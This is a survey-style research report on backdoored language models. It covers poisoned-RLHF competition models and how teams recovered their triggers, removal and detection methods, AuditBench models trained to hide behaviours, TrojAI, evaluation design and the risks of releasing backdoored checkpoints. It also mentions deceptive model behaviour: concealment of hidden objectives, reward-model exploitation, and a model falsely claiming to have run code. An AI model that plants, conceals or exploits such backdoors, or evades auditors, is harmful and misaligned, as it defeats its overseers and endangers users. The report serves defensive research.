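Here $v_i^r$ is the token's embedding in model $r$. TML listed the 1,000 tokens with the largest distances in each of a model's four comparisons, then kept only those in all four lists. This left 33 to 62 candidates for each of models 2 to 5, which reduced the number of possible five-token strings to at most about 900 million. The team then used random search, replacing one token at a time and keeping the change if the reward model's score fell.

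The shortlist for model 1 was much longer, at 480 tokens. Models 1 and 4 both tended to refuse in nearly the same words each time, so TML also narrowed the search on them by using gradients to find the 1,024 tokens most likely to suppress that refusal. This method produced the string that beat the planted trigger on model 4.

Mitka averaged each token's distance from its counterparts in the other four models and kept the tokens with the highest averages. When this produced only fragments of a phrase, Mitka guessed the missing pieces from the English words the fragments suggested, which was reasonable given the organisers' hint. Mitka then ordered the pieces by comparing how the models represented each sequence internally, which took much less computing than generating and scoring answers.

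Cod used a genetic algorithm instead of comparing the models. The algorithm searched for strings that made the first few tokens of harmful answers more likely, keeping the best strings found so far and repeatedly combining and altering them. The team used gradients to propose many of the changes. The harmful answers came from one of the poisoned models that Rando and Tramèr had released in 2023.

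The comparison seems to have helped a lot on model 5, where TML and Mitka scored close to the planted trigger and no other team scored below −1.23. On model 1, where TML's shortlist was about ten times as long, three lower-placed teams scored better than Mitka.

A defender who downloads a suspicious model won't usually have four others trained the same way but with different triggers, as Rando and colleagues acknowledge. The defender may have the public base model, but comparing against it would work less well, because training also changes the embeddings of ordinary words that are common in the safety data. A clean model trained on the same data would be a better comparison, though probably only the developer could make one.

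The 25% poisoning rate probably made the shortcut more effective too, since at a rate of 5% the trigger's tokens would appear in only a fifth as many prompts. Rando and colleagues suggest testing whether the winning methods still work at lower rates. A high rate may have the opposite effect on methods that remove backdoors, because a backdoor learned from 10,500 examples may be harder to erase than one learned from 2,000. The suite therefore probably makes detection look easier than it would be in practice, and may make removal look harder.

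### Was the competition worthwhile?

Members of all three winning teams co-wrote the competition report. According to the report, the event took a great deal of work for little return to the organisers, and it is unclear whether the findings did much to advance frontier research. The report leaves open whether this is a problem with security competitions in general or whether a better format would help.

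To help participants, the organisers let teams submit early and get feedback on part of the private test set, but this had little effect. Only three teams submitted early, two of those submissions were invalid, and none of the winners took part. The organisers were happier with the compute grants and with inviting the winners to the conference, which all three winning teams attended. They had also hoped for entries based on mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, but no team relied on it alone.

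The published suite contains the five chat models, the clean reward model, the poisoned reward models used in training, and the starter code. SPY Lab's *Poisoned Reward Model* page links one of the poisoned reward models to the chat model it helped to train, and the files for SPY Lab's *competition_reward_trojan5* include its weights. In March 2025, SPY Lab's Hugging Face listing also included the five poisoned training sets, each with about 42,500 rows, and an evaluation set about the size of the once-private test set. Researchers can therefore follow an attack from the data to the reward model and then to the chat model. They can no longer use the suite as a blind test, because the competition report prints all five triggers.

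The models were still in use in September 2026, when *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tested two of the chat models and described them as publicly available.

### Removing the backdoors

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) used all five chat models to test a way of removing backdoors when the defender knows roughly what the payload is but not the trigger. The researchers trained each model with DPO to prefer harmless answers. In a second version, they disturbed the model's internal activations during training to push it towards harmful answers, so that it learned to remain harmless despite the disturbance.

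Ordinary DPO strengthened the backdoor in model 1. The adversarial version was very successful on all five models, and the researchers found no substantial evidence that it made them worse when the trigger was absent. But the training data included the public, unaltered version of the Anthropic harmlessness pairs that the organisers had altered to plant the backdoors. A real defender would seldom have a clean copy of the corrupted data.

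Fu and colleagues tested two other removal methods on their own models. One fine-tunes a model on ordinary answers to prompts that contain the trigger, and the other trains it away from the poisoned answers. They acknowledge that the first requires the trigger and the second requires the poisoned data. The triggers and poisoned data for the competition models are public, so other researchers could measure how much less effective these methods are when the defender has to guess the trigger or the data.

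### Detecting the backdoors

Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, tried to distinguish planted triggers from other strings that make a model misbehave. Their full method looks for inputs that lead to a fixed phrase with unusually high probability. It worked perfectly on 12 test models from another collection, TrojAI, where each trigger produces a particular response. They could not apply it without major changes to the competition models, whose triggers make harmful answers more likely in general rather than producing one phrase. A detector that works on one kind of backdoor may therefore not work on models poisoned through feedback.

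On the competition models, Bhasin and colleagues tested only the last step of their method, which checks how stable a string's effect is. They made small changes to the planted triggers and the participants' strings, such as changing capitalization or adding a harmless phrase like a request to be concise. The planted triggers' effects were more stable under these changes. This step distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.90 for added phrases and 0.84 for character changes. AUC is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen planted trigger above a randomly chosen participant string, so guessing would give 0.5.

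These figures are imprecise because there are only five planted triggers. The right cut-off also varies between models. Adding a phrase changed the score of model 4's planted trigger by 73%, while it changed the scores of participants' strings by an average of 28% on model 2 and 54% on model 5. A cut-off loose enough to accept model 4's planted trigger would therefore also accept many of those strings.

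Another weakness of the percentages is that the reward model's zero point is arbitrary. A change of one point is 14% of a score of −7 but 100% of a score of −1, so a weak string can look unstable only because its score starts near zero. Measuring the change in points would avoid this problem, but Bhasin and colleagues would still need to account for differences in strength between the strings.

Haselhorst and colleagues developed a detector for a defender who knows neither the trigger nor the payload. They fine-tuned a trusted model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts were very unlikely to include the trigger, so the trusted model should learn the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then looked for prompts on which the two models still differed.

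Haselhorst and colleagues tested models 3 and 5, using Meta's LLaMA-2 7B chat model as the trusted one. On one of their measures, prompts that contained the trigger produced differences from the trusted model that were 65 and 95 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. But a defender who didn't know the trigger could not make that comparison. Of the 518 groups of prompts that such a defender might try, those with the largest differences were harmful requests, for example about explosives or identity theft. This suggests tampering with the model's refusals but reveals almost nothing about the trigger, and they don't expect their method to find arbitrary memorised strings.

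Even the evidence of tampering is uncertain. Two chat models that received separate safety training will differ on harmful requests whether or not either has a backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the effect is too concentrated to be ordinary variation, but they have no formal way to distinguish the two explanations. The organisers did not include in the suite an unpoisoned chat model trained with the competition's recipe, which would have served as a baseline.

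Haselhorst and colleagues used only two of the five models because they expected the other three to behave almost identically. Earlier results make that doubtful. TML's shortlist for model 1 was about ten times as long as its shortlists for the others, only models 1 and 4 tended to repeat the same refusal, and ordinary DPO strengthened the backdoor in only one model. Future studies should test all five and report the results separately.

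They also describe the models as trained with DPO, which is probably a mistake. According to SPY Lab's *Generation Model* page, the lab used RLHF. DPO also would not have used the published reward models. The description could lead readers to take results on this suite as evidence about backdoors planted through DPO.

### BackdoorLLM

*BACKDOORLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark with many more attacks and reports more than 200 experiments on six models. Its data-poisoning attacks use SFT with LoRA. The others edit the weights directly, alter the model's internal activations or tamper with examples of reasoning in the prompt. None of the attacks uses poisoned preference pairs or a poisoned reward model.

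In June 2026, BackdoorLLM's Hugging Face account listed 25 models and one dataset of about 4,200 rows. The first ten models on the list are Llama-2 models from February 2025. Five have 70 billion parameters and comply with harmful requests when triggered, and five have 13 billion and refuse ordinary ones.

Li and colleagues' success rates should also be compared with those of the clean models. With a one-word trigger, their poisoned Mistral 7B complied with 89.8% of harmful requests. But the original model had already complied with about 84%, with or without the trigger, so the backdoor could not raise the rate by much. The same attack had a much clearer effect on LLaMA-2 13B, where the success rate was 90.9% with the trigger and 9.1% without it.

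These models are useful for developing defences against backdoors in general, but they are weak evidence about feedback poisoning. Clean feedback training nearly eliminated Sanderson and colleagues' SFT backdoor, while ordinary DPO strengthened one of the competition's PPO backdoors. The two studies used different models and data, so nobody yet knows how much of the difference comes from how the attackers planted the backdoors.

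Some researchers already prefer to reuse BackdoorLLM's attacks without its models. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) takes two payloads from the benchmark but tests its removal method on newly trained Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models. This provides evidence about more recent models, but other groups can't compare their results directly unless they obtain the same checkpoints.

### Newer releases

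Two releases from the past two years come close to filling the gap. *ToxScreen* (2026) is a benchmark for recovering unknown triggers, released with all of its poisoned models and its evaluation code. It covers several base models, trigger types and payloads. After poisoning, some of its models performed very differently on tests of truthfulness, and some became easier to jailbreak in general, so a defender might notice a problem without knowing the trigger. However, the benchmark does not compare poisoning at different stages of feedback training.

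The other release uses a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. *Open source replication of the auditing game model organism* provides a version of it with a hidden objective, along with the training data. The model exploits known biases in the reward models used for RLHF and conceals that it does so. This makes it relevant to feedback training, but the objective did not come from an attacker flipping preference labels, because the developers planted it to test auditing methods.

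Researchers have published newer attacks on feedback training, apparently without releasing the poisoned models. Baumann's *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment* applied Rando and Tramèr's attack to DPO and three related methods, and its models would complement the PPO ones. The checkpoints from Sanderson and colleagues' experiments and from Guo and colleagues' attack on RLVR do not appear to be public either.

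### What the public models lack

The most obvious limitation is the age of the base model. Both SPY Lab sets use LLaMA-2, which Meta released in 2023. The attack, or a defence against it, might work on LLaMA-2 but fail on a current model with longer safety training.

The public models' poisoning rates also limit their usefulness. The competition models were all poisoned at 25%. The 2023 set includes lower rates, but the 4% chat model falls just short of a working general backdoor. A more useful series would use the same trigger at 3%, 5%, 10% and 25%, letting researchers see where a detector stops working. Each model would also need a clean counterpart. Haselhorst and colleagues had none, so they could not rule out ordinary differences in safety training.

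Neither SPY Lab paper describes checkpoints saved at different points during PPO. Such checkpoints could show whether a detector responds to a backdoor planted through PPO before the backdoor works reliably. Haselhorst and colleagues' detector did this for one of their own backdoors, which they planted through SFT, and began to respond within a few dozen training steps. If the same happens during PPO, a developer could catch an attack before training finishes.

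There are also no repeated runs with different random seeds. The organisers trained one competition model for each trigger, so nobody can tell whether model 1 behaves differently because of its trigger or because of chance during training.

Saving all 192 models from the grid of training runs described earlier would fill most of these gaps. At two bytes per parameter, their full weights would take about 2.1 terabytes. Saving only the LoRA adapters from DPO and PPO would reduce that considerably. The grid would still need runs for RLVR and for models newer than Llama 3 and Qwen3.

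## What makes a set of poisoned models a fair test of defences

Saving every model from a training grid would give defenders many models to test on, but the test could still be unfair. A defence might score well because it detects how the organisers built the models, or badly because some of the models never learned the planted behaviour. Most of the evidence on both problems comes from large collections whose makers planted the behaviour without feedback poisoning, usually through SFT.

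### When a suite measures its own construction

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or giving only praise to users who say they work at Anthropic.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, both forms of SFT. In transcript distillation, the model learned from 3,000 chats that demonstrate the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, it learned from 40,000 invented documents about a model that behaves that way. The trained models often revealed the behaviour when asked about it, so a further stage trained them not to. This stage used SFT for half of the models and KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) for the other half. KTO is a kind of feedback training that uses answers individually marked as good or bad,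 but here it mainly concealed behaviours that SFT had already planted.

An automated investigator built on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best extra tool. With that tool, a second model writes up to 100 openings, which the tested model continues as plain text outside the chat format.

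The tool's success depended heavily on how the suspect model had been trained. On document-trained models, it reached 86.6% after SFT concealment and 82.6% after KTO. On transcript-trained models with KTO concealment, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of the 12 did worse than chat. Tools that read or alter a model's internal activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with SFT concealment, but lowered it by three to four points on both kinds of model with KTO concealment.

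A benchmark with only one of these kinds of model would therefore have misled researchers about which tools to use. The best tool probably succeeded because document-trained models learned the behaviour from plain text, so continuing plain text brings some of that material back. Sheshadri and colleagues also tuned their tools on 12 models that all had SFT concealment, which may have contributed to the poor results on KTO models. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise finds that interpretability results depend strongly on how researchers trained the test models.

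Document training can also change a model in ways unrelated to the hidden behaviour. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, rebuilt four of the AuditBench behaviours and found that the models began to treat fiction as fact. The original Qwen3-14B gave a 1% probability that Harry Potter is real, which rose to 55% after document training. A detector could therefore identify such models from their answers about Harry Potter without detecting the hidden behaviour.

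Nutter and colleagues reduced the figure to 25% by training the same update on the pretrained model and then adding it to the chat model. In Llama 3.3 70B this also made the intended behaviour much weaker, but concealment training then restored most of the lost strength.

A feedback-poisoned suite could contain similar giveaways. PPO sometimes produces models that give empty or repetitive answers, so if the organisers tuned the poisoned runs more carefully than the clean ones, a detector could separate the two groups by fluency alone.

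Ordinary mistakes have the same effect. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 of the investigator's transcripts for behaviour that nobody had planted, and found that some KTO models finished an answer and then wrote the user's next message. On average, 11.2% of the KTO training examples had a user's message where the model's answer belonged. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of answers that continued into a user's message fell from 66.3% to 0.6%.

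### Checking that the behaviour is there

AuditBench also includes smaller models built on Qwen3-14B. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened 13 of these against two preregistered criteria before using them to test a detection method. On prompts meant to bring out the behaviour, a model had to show it more than 50% of the time. Its rate also had to exceed that of the original Qwen3-14B, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points.

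Only seven models passed. The six that failed included those meant to flatter users, defer to users' mistakes, promote themselves and subtly favour Russian interests.

A failure doesn't prove that the behaviour is absent. The prompts may not have brought it out, the automated judge may have missed a subtle bias, or the original model may already have flattered users so much that there was little room for a difference. The result also doesn't apply to the 56 Llama models. Sheshadri and colleagues had checked those against a weaker standard, which required only that each model show its behaviour more than the untrained model did.

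Even so, a few models in which the planted behaviour failed to take hold can reverse a ranking of detectors. Suppose a suite contained these 13 models and 13 untouched ones, and the six failures behaved exactly like the untouched models. A detector that identified hidden behaviour perfectly would catch 7 of the 13, or 54%, and its AUC would be 0.77. A detector that picked up only traces of the concealment training would catch all 13, and its AUC would be 1.0.

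Kane and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only the seven models that passed. Their method trains a small share of a model's adjustable parameters on examples related to a suspected behaviour, on the theory that a model which already has the behaviour will learn it faster. The method distinguished all seven from Qwen3-14B, but Qwen3-14B had received none of the AuditBench training, so any part of that training might have caused the difference. For five other models, Kane and colleagues trained controls on the same user prompts with well-behaved answers. These controls are much better comparisons, though each was trained on only about half as many examples.

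Checking what a model writes is especially important for feedback poisoning. The two DPO-trained models in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* learned the poisoned preference but seldom acted on it. Both would fail the 50% criterion, though an organiser who checked only their preferences would have recorded them as complete successes.

The timing of the backdoor check matters too. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) measured backdoors after pretraining, SFT, DPO and GRPO. In a 4-billion-parameter model, one version of the attack succeeded 1.1% of the time after pretraining, 16.2% after SFT and 12.5% at the end. A check straight after the poisoned stage would have suggested that the attack had failed. Clean models trained at each size showed the payload 0.0% of the time at every stage. Against that baseline, even a 12.5% success rate is strong evidence of a backdoor,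 so a fixed 50% threshold would be too strict.

An organiser also has to check what else the training changed. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that a test model should show the planted behaviour, keep its general abilities, and produce natural-looking answers and internal activations. According to that paper, *The Model Organism Lottery* measured only the planted behaviour.

### TrojAI's hidden tests

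The largest collection comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. It has 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, according to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). Only 194 are large language models, all built by fine-tuning. The closest to feedback poisoning are 1,912 small reinforcement-learning agents that navigate simulated worlds. To plant a backdoor in an agent, the organisers changed its rewards so that it learned to fail when a trigger appeared.

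TrojAI used sequestered evaluation, in which researchers submit their code and an organiser runs it on hidden models. Each team packed its detector into a container and uploaded it. A server at NIST, the US standards agency, ran the container in a virtual machine without network access and posted the results on a public leaderboard. A small practice set let teams find software faults first. TrojAI chose this method mainly to keep the test automatic, because people could have studied the test models by hand if teams had received them. Sequestered evaluation also limits who can obtain the models.

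Each detection round began with three sets of models. Teams could download the training set. They could also run their code on the hidden test set about every 12 hours and see the score, so they might gradually have adapted their code to that set. The organisers used the third set, the holdout, to check whether this had happened.

In the image-classification round of February 2021, several entries did much better on the training models than on the hidden ones. But the teams that Reese and colleagues examined did not do significantly better on the test set than on the holdout, so they apparently had not overfitted to the test set.

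Testing detectors on models from a different round caused more problems. The evaluators ran detectors from three successive image-classification rounds on the models from all three. Some that did well on their own round did poorly on the others. One team's later entries transferred better, perhaps because the team had seen more kinds of model by then. A hidden set built with the same recipe as the public one would not have revealed the poor transfer between rounds.

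Detectors for language models can be just as fragile. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) varied the poisoning rate, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. On one dataset, these changes cut a detector's accuracy from 100% to 0%. Both unusually gentle and unusually aggressive training could hide a backdoor. Reese and colleagues report a similar pattern across TrojAI, where many detectors worked well with a new architecture or data source but were extremely sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. A second training recipe may therefore be more useful for testing detectors than another base model.

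The choice of trigger and payload can also make a test too easy. In TrojAI's first language-model round, the organisers trained models to give fixed responses to fixed phrases. A poisoned model would often complete its trigger when given the first word. For a later round, they chose a less rigid payload, in which the model answers the question correctly and then advertises an invented product.

### Backdoors that work only sometimes

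Requiring every backdoor to work well creates a different bias. In a 2023 question-answering round, TrojAI's organisers accepted a poisoned model only if it scored above 0.75 on inputs with the trigger. In a 2024 language-model round, they required a success rate above 95%. The programme ended with 28,235 leftover models, some surplus and some that had missed the standards for release.

Reese and colleagues later ran the submitted detectors on some of the rejected models. In the question-answering round, most of the weak backdoors scored between 0.1 and 0.4, yet the median drop in AUC was less than 0.05. In the language-model round, however, the four teams' detectors that were perfect on the official test had widely varying AUCs on 12 models with weaker backdoors, and the worst was close to chance.

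The second result is less precise than it looks, because the official test also had only 12 models and "weaker" means only that every trigger worked less than 95% of the time. But the two rounds together show that a detector's performance on strong backdoors does not reliably predict its performance on weak ones. An attacker may be satisfied with a weak backdoor if thousands of people use the model, because it will still work on some of them.

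Kane and colleagues' screening has the same drawback as TrojAI's standards. It makes sense for a first test of a method, but a suite that discards weak backdoors can't show where detection stops working. The organisers should keep every model, publish how strongly each one shows the payload, and report results separately for strong, weak and failed backdoors. Flagging a model with a failed backdoor is correct if the detector is meant to find data tampering, but a false positive if it is meant to find working backdoors.

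### Scores that reward doing nothing

The choice of measure can also distort the results, even when the set of models is fair. TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities, and some spent a lot of time adjusting them without getting better at telling poisoned models from clean ones. The organisers then switched to AUC, which depends only on how the detector ranks the models.

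For methods that remove backdoors from language models, TrojAI used a score named fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\mathrm{MMLU}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{MMLU}_{\text{before}}}$$

ASR is the attack success rate, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A method that halves the ASR and keeps 90% of the model's MMLU score gets 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. For clean models, which have no backdoor to remove, the organisers set the ASR factor to 1.

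This rule gives full marks for leaving a clean model unchanged. The leaderboard's average MMLU scores imply that the hidden set had 12 poisoned models and 9 clean ones, so a method that returned all 21 unchanged would have scored 9/21, or about 0.43. The best entry scored 0.52, only slightly better than doing nothing. Reporting separate scores for the poisoned and clean models would have made this clear.

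### Requirements for a feedback-poisoned suite

The existing public models lack clean counterparts, which should come from more than one training recipe. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that had produced no false alarms on clean models from a single recipe. When the test included clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, the detector flagged two of six. Rescaling the measured weight changes removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that test.

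Six clean models are still too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even with no false alarms among them, the true rate could be as high as 39% at the usual 95% confidence level. The training grid described earlier would produce 24 clean chat models, which would lower that limit to about 12%. Getting it below 5% would take about 60 clean models. If half used DPO and half PPO, training them would take roughly 430 GPU-hours on the same assumptions as the grid, half as many as the grid needs. Models that share a base are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty would be somewhat larger.

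Twins can also make detection too easy. The top two teams in the 2024 competition found triggers by comparing related models, and a poisoned model and its twin would be an even better pair to compare. Organisers need the twins to measure each backdoor, but the hidden test should give a detector one model at a time, without its twin. The detector could still use the public base model, as a real defender could.

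The suite should vary the poisoning rate separately for each training stage, as Sanderson and colleagues do, and report the number of altered examples as well as the percentage. *ToxScreen* shows that a large release with several poisoning rates is feasible. It includes about 800 backdoored models in six sizes, from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

A workable division between public and hidden models might look like this:

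| | Public models | Hidden models |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | The four in the frozen recipe | The same four, plus one newer family |
| Poisoned stage | Preference pairs, through DPO or a reward model and PPO | The same, plus poisoned SFT data and poisoned RLVR prompts |
| Training settings | The frozen recipe | Several learning rates, KL penalties and training lengths |
| Poisoning rates | 0%, 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% | The same range, with some rates in between |
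| Triggers and payloads | One trigger type and two payloads | New triggers, and at least one new payload |
| Clean models | 24, including a twin for every poisoned model | At least 60, across all the settings |
| Behaviour checks | Rates with and without the trigger, after every stage | The same, published when the test closes |
| Records | Data rows, code, settings and seeds | The same, held by the organiser until the test closes |

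The hidden models should differ from the public ones in ways that the organisers can name. If a detector does well on hidden models from the frozen recipe and badly on those with a new learning rate, its developers learn what to fix, which a single overall score would not show them. For the same reason, a few hidden models should each differ from the public ones in only one setting.

Organisers can publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, for each hidden model before the test opens. Anyone could then confirm that the organisers had not replaced a model after seeing the results. If the organisers found a fault like the one in AuditBench's KTO data, they would have to announce the correction and run every detector again.

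### Adaptive attackers and natural flaws

One objection is that a real attacker will not choose an attack from the suite. Someone who knows how a detector works can adjust the training until the detector misses the backdoor, as the experiments with gentle and aggressive training showed. Organisers cannot cover the alternatives by adding models, because there are too many. Reese and colleagues estimate that the settings varied in one image-classification round allowed about 900 million different models, of which they could analyse around 300.

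High scores on a fixed suite can't show that a defence is safe to rely on. Low scores are more conclusive, because a detector that misses an ordinary label-flipping attack is unlikely to catch one designed to evade it. Researchers can also use a suite to answer narrower questions, such as whether a backdoor must be stronger for one detector to catch it than for another, or whether one detector raises more false alarms than another when the learning rate changes.

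Organisers could also add an adaptive round. After teams submitted their detectors, attackers would receive the code and a limited computing budget and try to train a backdoored model that evades them. Attackers would have to show that the backdoor still worked, because a model whose backdoor had failed could also go undetected. DPO would suit this round best because it takes much less computing than PPO.

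TrojAI's detectors often flagged clean models that had learned misleading shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker could exploit some of these shortcuts as they would a planted backdoor, so counting every alarm on a clean model as an error would penalize detectors for finding real flaws. Evaluators could instead check these alarms by hand and record confirmed flaws in a separate category.

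Including a few models with well-documented natural flaws would test whether a defence developed on planted backdoors can also find a problem that arose by accident. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, sometimes claims to have run code when it has no means of doing so. When Kane and colleagues trained only 5% of the adapter's parameters on examples of this behaviour, the model reached 64% of the score it got when they trained all of them. The figure was 0% for two behaviours that earlier searches had not found in the model, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs.

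## The benefits and dangers of releasing working backdoored models

Defenders must download the public half of a test suite to use it, and if they can download it, so can almost anyone else. Whether that is acceptable depends on what defenders gain, who could get hurt, and how much of the harm people could already do without the release.

### What defenders gain

Public checkpoints open the field to people with little computing power, such as the students who entered the 2024 competition on small grants. They also let better-funded groups check whether a detector is just picking up a quirk of its developers' training. Haselhorst and colleagues trained four backdoored models themselves and tested their detector on four more from other groups, including two from the competition. One of their measures rates how well the ten highest-ranked groups of prompts match the hidden behaviour, on a scale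 from 0 to 1. Their own models scored between 0.32 and 0.74, and the outside models between 0.30 and 0.68. A random ranking would score about 0.02. The similar ranges are good evidence that the detector doesn't depend on one group's training methods.

Released weights also make surprising results easier to check. In 2024, Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* paper reported that backdoors could survive standard safety training, but the models were versions of Claude, whose weights are not public. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to replicate this with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The replicators could not tell from Anthropic's paper which optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) it used, and the choice seemed to affect whether the backdoor survived in their own runs. They also found that a technique that had made Anthropic's backdoors harder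 to remove had the opposite effect on theirs.

Teaching the models to talk like pirates suppressed four of the replicators' five backdoors. The replicators predict the same training would work on Anthropic's models, but only someone with those weights can find out. They published their own models, so anyone who doubts their results can test the same weights.

Testing detectors also requires models that definitely contain a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner caught 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With samples this small, the true detection rate could be from about 74% to 96%, and the false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. Releasing more models known to be backdoored or clean would narrow both ranges. Ordinary models from a public hub can't serve this purpose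 because nobody knows which of them have backdoors.

### Using the trigger to obtain dangerous answers

The most obvious danger is that someone downloads a model, adds the trigger to a dangerous request and uses the answer to harm other people.

Leaving the trigger out of the paper would give little protection. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a method that recovered one of the trigger's tokens from the weights alone for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the test. Those models were small, and one token is only part of a trigger phrase. But the competition teams didn't know the triggers either, and they still found strings that worked.

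Rando and colleagues defended their release on other grounds, arguing that a 7B LLaMA model has a "highly limited" ability to give instructions for illegal activities and that such information is usually easy to find online. They did not measure that ability. Their reward model scored how harmful an answer looked, not whether its instructions would work. Still, the first claim is plausible for a small model from 2023.

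The argument is easier to assess as a comparison:

$$\text{added capability} = C_{\text{released}} - \max\big(C_{\text{search}},\, C_{\text{open}}\big)$$

Here $C$ is how much a source helps someone carry out a harmful task. $C_{\text{released}}$ is the value for the backdoored model with its trigger, $C_{\text{search}}$ for ordinary online information, and $C_{\text{open}}$ for the best freely available model that already complies with harmful requests. If the result is zero or negative, the release provides no additional help with the task.

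The organisers compared $C_{\text{released}}$ only with $C_{\text{search}}$. That comparison gets worse as base models improve, because a capable model can do things a web page can't, such as adapt instructions to the equipment someone has or work out why an attempt failed. Some newer research releases use models with 70 billion parameters, so their developers can't rely on the limited knowledge of a small model.

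However, $C_{\text{open}}$ rises as base models improve, because people quickly strip the safeguards from open ones. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, Garcia, May and colleagues (2026) found 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies. About 41% of all the entries they found had 3 to 8 billion parameters, a range that includes the competition models. One account published uncensored versions of 72 base model families in 79 days, so a popular new model probably gets an uncensored version soon after release.

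Uncensored models also seem to comply about as readily as a triggered research model. Garcia and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. *BEEAR backdoored Model 4*, a public 7B research model, has an attack success rate of 80% or 85%, depending on the grader. The tests differ, so the small gap means little. The research model also scores only 3.62 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, so someone looking for dangerous help could probably get better help elsewhere.

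People who build on uncensored models appear to care a great deal about convenience. Garcia and colleagues identified 1,643 GitHub applications that use or recommend these models, and classified 25% as explicitly malicious. Almost a third of the applications relied on one family of models, Dolphin, which users can install with a single command. These figures describe published software and don't measure harm. GPT-5 assigned the labels in a single pass, and nobody checked them against human judgement. By comparison, SPY Lab's page for one of the competition models showed 43 downloads in a month in late 2024.

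The comparison with uncensored models doesn't cover every release. If the base model's weights are private, the public can't make an uncensored version, so releasing a backdoored copy would add a lot to what people can do. A release could also add capability if the base model's developer had kept dangerous material out of the training data and the poisoned examples put it back. Poisoned SFT data is a greater worry than flipped preference pairs because it contains full compliant answers.

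Most uncensored models come from people who want unrestricted models, not from researchers testing defences, so withholding a few research models would hardly reduce the supply. This is a response to critics who might say that anyone releasing a new model can use the excuse that similar models are already available, which is true only because so many people have already used it.

There appears to be no documented case of anyone using a released research backdoor to obtain dangerous answers. People who run a model themselves gain little from a trigger, since they can remove the safeguards directly. A trigger is more useful against a model that someone else runs without knowing about the backdoor.

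### Copies that lose their warning

A research group may label its model clearly, but someone else can copy, compress or merge it and leave off the label. If a company then builds a product on the result, anyone who knows the published trigger can get past that product's safeguards. Other payloads could harm the company's customers, for example by making the model leak their data when the trigger appears.

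The best-known demonstration is *PoisonGPT* (2023), in which Huynh and Hardouin describe how their company, Mithril Security, edited the open model GPT-J-6B to give a false answer about the Moon landing. The company uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under an account name one letter away from that of EleutherAI, which made the original. The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a test about toxic language, differed from the original's by only 0.1%, which is unsurprising because the test is unrelated to the Moon landing.

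According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), the model's page included a warning that the account was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research, but did not disclose that the model would spread a falsehood. People downloaded it more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it. Huynh told Vice that the downloaders probably knew about the tampering. Nobody has shown that the model fooled a real user, and Mithril had a commercial reason to stress the danger because it was promoting a product for verifying where models come from.

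Hugging Face acted after the company publicly admitted what it had done, so the episode doesn't show that the platform could have spotted the model on its own. The model was also edited directly rather than poisoned through feedback, but a model poisoned through preference pairs would reach users the same way.

Less deliberate cases are easy to find. Featherless' *dolphin llama3 8B sleeper agent standard lora* (2024) is a commercial host's page for a model from the research group Cadenza Labs. The page recommends the model for general tasks, including chatbots, and never mentions a backdoor. But it says the original model card lacks details of training data and risks, and it advises users to run their own tests. The host's page for a related model, *dolphin llama3 8B sleeper agent distilled lora*, also presents it as a general language model.

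The same host kept the warning for another backdoored model. Featherless' *What is WWTCyberLab/trojan-qwen-4b?* states plainly that the model has a working backdoor for security research. The difference suggests that the warning for the Cadenza Labs model was missing from the start, because Cadenza Labs had left most of the card blank. The clearer page also prints the trigger, which is a drawback.

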